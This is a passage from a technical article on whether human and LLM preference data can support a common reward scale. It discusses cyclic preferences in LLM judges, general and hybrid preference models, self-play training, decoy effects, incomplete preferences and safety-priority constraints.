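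Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions, with no formula linking response time to strength of preference. Their method groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give faster choices larger reward gaps. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the times removed the benefit, so it came from the times themselves. Their language-model experiment used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, as the signal of strength.

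The choice of groups determines whether this method can link tasks. If one annotator judges both medicine and code, ranking all their choices together compares medical gaps with coding gaps. But programs may take longer to read, so the ranking could reflect the length of the text. Putting medicine and code in separate groups removes that error, but also removes the only direct evidence about how their units compare.

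## When there is no common scale to recover

Cross-prompt comparisons, stated amounts and lotteries can reveal a shared scale only if the person answering has one. In the earlier example, the developer was indifferent between policies M and C, which revealed that the medical unit was worth 2.5 coding units. Suppose a second question of the same kind implies a ratio of 0.5, and she stands by both answers after thinking them over. Then no single ratio fits both answers. She might also decline to choose between the policies at all. If she has no shared scale, more data can't uncover one, so she has to construct one or manage without it.

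### Cycles

Xiao and colleagues give a classic example in which a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences are intransitive, so no score can represent them, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

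A single judge can also contradict itself, and researchers have counted how often language models do. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models judge three chatbots' responses to the same prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses two preference datasets. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports every comparison that JEV, a model tested on political science tasks, made among 80 texts.

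| Judge | Material | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot responses | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot responses | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Preference datasets | 10.8% |
| JEV | 80 texts | 0.8% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. For example, *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as untestable if the first two verdicts favour the same response, because no cycle is then possible. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of all triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. The order of the responses affected its verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where the order made no difference.

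Noise can produce cycles even when a scale exists. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. With one vote per pair, 13% of such triples form a cycle.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend counting cycles before relying on a ranking. They asked three small language models to prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, and found that the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. In the Bradley-Terry model they used for comparison, the rate falls because each new case extends the range of scores, which makes most pairs easy to judge. But they drew the real cases as random subsets of a fixed pool, and the expected cycle rate of such subsets is the same at every size, whatever process produced the choices. The constant rate is therefore not evidence against a common scale.

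Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better test. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They checked for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of the two majorities. This condition holds whenever each item has one score and the noise is independent with the same distribution for every item. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than such noise could explain, and they persisted when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed.

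City populations lie on one scale, so these violations show only that a model's judgements don't follow it. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of several rankings, with each answer drawn from one of them. For one model, two of the rankings put Denver third among 50 cities, while the main ranking put it 41st. Human answers to the car dilemmas split into a ranking that favours children and pregnant women (59%), one that favours law-abiding, high-status people (26%) and a third that resembles neither (15%). A developer has to decide how much weight to give each of these three rankings. The mixture often predicted unseen pairs better than a single score did, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated the rankings independently and that correlated noise could produce a similar pattern.

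Preferences can also form a cycle when each response has a single underlying value, if the noise is lopsided, as *Time will tell* (2018) points out. Suppose annotators always perceive A as worth 3. They perceive B as worth 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 otherwise, and C as worth 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Yet their average perceived values are 3, 3.2 and 2.8, so B is the best response on average. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) makes the related point that a model with transitive preferences can often reproduce the noisy choices that nontransitive preferences generate.

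Much of the evidence on cyclic preferences in people comes from choices between gambles. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), 25% of subjects initially violated transitivity on at least one of five triples, but only 12% did by the end. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reanalyses 26 people's repeated choices among five gambles and finds that nine were fully consistent and five were far from consistent. Practice seems to remove some cycles, but we can't infer from gambles how often people's preferences between chatbot responses are cyclic.

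### Preference models without a single score

A reward model can't represent a cycle because it gives each response one number. In 2024, Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed the general preference model, which gives each response a list of numbers v(y) and calculates the log odds of choosing y over y' as

s(y, y') = v(y)ᵀ W v(y'), where Wᵀ = −W

The condition on the matrix W makes s(y, y') equal to −s(y', y), so the probabilities for a pair add to 1. With two numbers per response, we can draw each v(y) as an arrow of length 1. The log odds are a constant times the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. If three arrows are 120 degrees apart and the constant is 0.8, each response has log odds of 0.69 against the next one around the circle, so it wins two thirds of the time.

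Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a limitation. An arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle on one side of it, and three arrows that form a cycle never fit into one half-circle. This version therefore can't represent a fourth response that beats all three. Longer lists help, but for any fixed length, some cycles still leave no room for such a response. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

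s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

With a high enough r(y), the fourth response wins regardless of the cycle. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, the hybrid scored 70.95% with an 8-billion-parameter base model, compared with 70.10% for Bradley-Terry and 70.08% for the general preference model. With a 2-billion-parameter base, the scores were 57.63%, 55.93% and 56.40%, in the same order. These small gains don't show that the hybrid learned real cycles. The researchers tested cycles directly only on data they constructed from ratings of several qualities, and they note that the cyclic part may also carry ordinary ranking information.

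Without a score to maximise, training needs another objective. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed treating training as a game between two policies, in which a policy's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Against it, response A wins half the time on average, because A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time. If one response beats all the others, the solution is to always give that response.

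Self-play algorithms approach the equilibrium in rounds. Each round multiplies the probability of a response y by e^(η·P), where P is the chance that y beats a response from the current policy and η sets the step size. Huang and colleagues start with extra weight on the ordinary score and gradually bring in the cyclic part. With the smaller preference model, their policy won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 40.9% for standard self-play with a Bradley-Terry model. The two setups differ in both the preference model and the algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of representing cycles.

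Neither technique puts prompts on a shared scale. In the hybrid model, adding an offset b(x) that depends only on the prompt to r(y) still does not change the model's predictions. The game averages win probabilities over prompts, so removing a spelling mistake still counts as much as removing dangerous advice if equal majorities prefer the two corrections. Game-based training therefore needs its own justification for weighting prompts this way.

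### Choices that depend on the alternatives shown

Suppose 60% of annotators choose a short medical answer over a detailed one. The developer then adds a third answer, which copies the detailed one but contains an obvious error. Now 50% choose the detailed answer, 35% the short one and 15% the flawed copy. Psychologists call this shift toward the detailed answer the decoy effect.

Fixed scores can't explain the reversal. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its score, so the ratio of choices for the detailed answer to choices for the short one should stay at 40 to 60. Other random-utility models allow that ratio to change. But if a response's perceived value doesn't depend on the other options, adding an option can't increase the share of an existing one, and here the detailed answer's share rose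 from 40% to 50%.

*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) points out that someone's choices between pairs of three options don't determine which they would choose when offered all three. This matters when one task's data come from isolated pairs and another's from long rankings, like those of the 2022 contractors. The difference in format alone could then change the gaps between scores. A developer can check for this by having annotators compare the same two responses both on their own and within a longer list.

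### No preference either way

An annotator asked whether a moving poem or a safe prescription is the better response may have no view, which violates completeness. If the interface forces a choice, the votes may split about evenly, and Bradley-Terry training then gives the two responses about equal scores, as if they were equally good.

When annotators split evenly between a poem and a prescription, a small improvement to one of them can show whether the two are equally good or incomparable. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer a revised poem to the original. If the original and the prescription are equally good, about 62% should also prefer the revised poem to the prescription. If that vote stays even, the original and the prescription are probably incomparable. A small shift is harder to interpret, because comparisons across tasks may just be noisier.

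Developers can also let annotators decline to choose. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects could select several options at once. Those who chose less consistently took longer and selected more options. The paper suggests that they may have lacked clear preferences, though differences in ability could also explain the slower choices.

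Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that part of utility theory still holds without completeness. Under suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a utility function that gives p a higher average than q whenever the person prefers p to q. But p can also have the higher average when the person has no preference between them. Later work, including a 2004 paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, uses a set of utility functions, where p is at least as good as q if and only if its average is at least as high under every function in the set.

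A set of units can still settle many choices. Take the utilities from the standard gambles, which were 0, 0.8 and 1 for the medical responses and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the programs. Suppose the two prompts are equally common, and the developer is sure only that the whole medical range is worth between one and four times the whole coding range. Call this ratio k. She can make one of two improvements:

| Medical improvement | Coding improvement | Medical gain minus coding gain | At k = 1 | At k = 4 | Better choice |
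|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor to good | Middling to good | k − 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Medical |
| Middling to good | Poor to good | 0.2k − 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Coding |
| Middling to good | Middling to good | 0.2k − 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | Undetermined |

Each difference is linear in k, so she only needs to check the two extremes. The first two rows have a clear answer even though she has no exact exchange rate. For the last row, she needs a further rule, such as keeping the current policy unless a change improves on it for every admissible k. With a wide range of ratios, that rule would block most changes that help one task and hurt another.

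### Harms that no gain in style can offset

A developer may hold that no improvement in style makes up for a serious harm. Let p be a safe, well-written answer, q a safe but plain one, and r a dangerous one. Continuity requires some mixture of p and r to be as good as q. Under a strict priority for safety, any mixture with a chance of r is worse than q, and p alone is better than q. No mixture is therefore as good as q, so no finite utilities can represent the developer's preferences.

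A weighted sum can reproduce this priority when each response is either harmful or safe. If style scores run from 0 to 10 and a harm subtracts 11 points, no gain in style can offset a certain harm. But a 1% chance of harm subtracts only 0.11 points on average, so a style gain of 0.2 outweighs it. Raising the penalty to 1,100 points prevents any style gain from outweighing a 1% chance of harm, but a gain of 0.2 still outweighs a 0.01% chance.

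Taken literally, a strict priority would make style almost irrelevant, because nearly every response carries some tiny risk. A more practical rule is to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the chance of serious harm below a limit of, say, one in 10,000. Training can enforce this by subtracting a multiple of the estimated harm from the reward and raising that multiple until the policy meets the limit. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many points of style a harm is worth, but she does need to know the absolute chance of harm on each prompt, which she can't get from comparisons of which response is more harmful.

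### Tasks with different standards

According to Lambert, developers and data vendors agree on detailed instructions for each task, and people outside the lab normally don't see them. Suppose the medical instructions favour caution and completeness, while the coding instructions favour brevity. Reward models trained under the two sets of instructions could each predict their own annotators' preferences perfectly and still measure different things.

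Anchor items can expose the problem. Suppose both groups rate a brief, direct answer and a long, careful one. The medical group gives them 1 and 3, while the coding group gives them 3 and 1. The line through these points is

medical rating = 4 − coding rating

so a better program would get a lower score on the medical scale. If the coding group were merely more lenient, the line would slope upwards and the conversion could work. Here no positive affine transformation can reconcile the ratings, because the groups disagree about which answer is better.

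The developer can write one standard for both tasks, such as how well a response serves the person who asked, and have annotators use it to rate a sample of responses from each task. The resulting scale depends on the developer's choice of what should count as better, and neither of the original datasets contains that choice.

### When an approximate scale is good enough

Preferences that don't fit a scale exactly may still fit one closely enough for a particular decision. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy, partly intransitive preferences. Its data pipeline corrects contradictory labels or gives them less weight. Labels from people and language models together reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. But removing contradictions makes the data look more consistent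 than the annotators are, so the cleaned data can't show whether a scale existed.

The defence works best for decisions that need only a ranking. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three chatbots were close in quality, where a wrong choice matters little. After averaging over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that one response can beat every other even when some of the others form a cycle. According to Xiao and colleagues' Copeland result, reward modelling still ranks that response first when each pair has one label.

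Preferences that rank responses almost consistently may still not give useful differences in score. *JEV versus LLMs* found that when JEV preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 98% of cases. But strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of the other two, held in only 80%. Keeping the best response to each prompt could still work, because that only requires the order. Averaging scores over prompts might not, because the average also depends on the size of the differences.

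Within a prompt, a developer can hold out some pairs and check whether a mixture or a general preference model predicts them better than a single score does. The developer can also simulate votes from the fitted scores to estimate how many preference cycles to expect from noise alone.

She can test the ratio of units across prompts by making further choices between policies. At the ratio of 2.5, raising the medical response from poor to middling is worth 2.0, twice as much as raising the program from poor to good. If she still prefers the coding improvement, a policy trained on the weighted sum would make a trade she rejects. Errors matter much less when the two sides of a trade are nearly equal on the scale.
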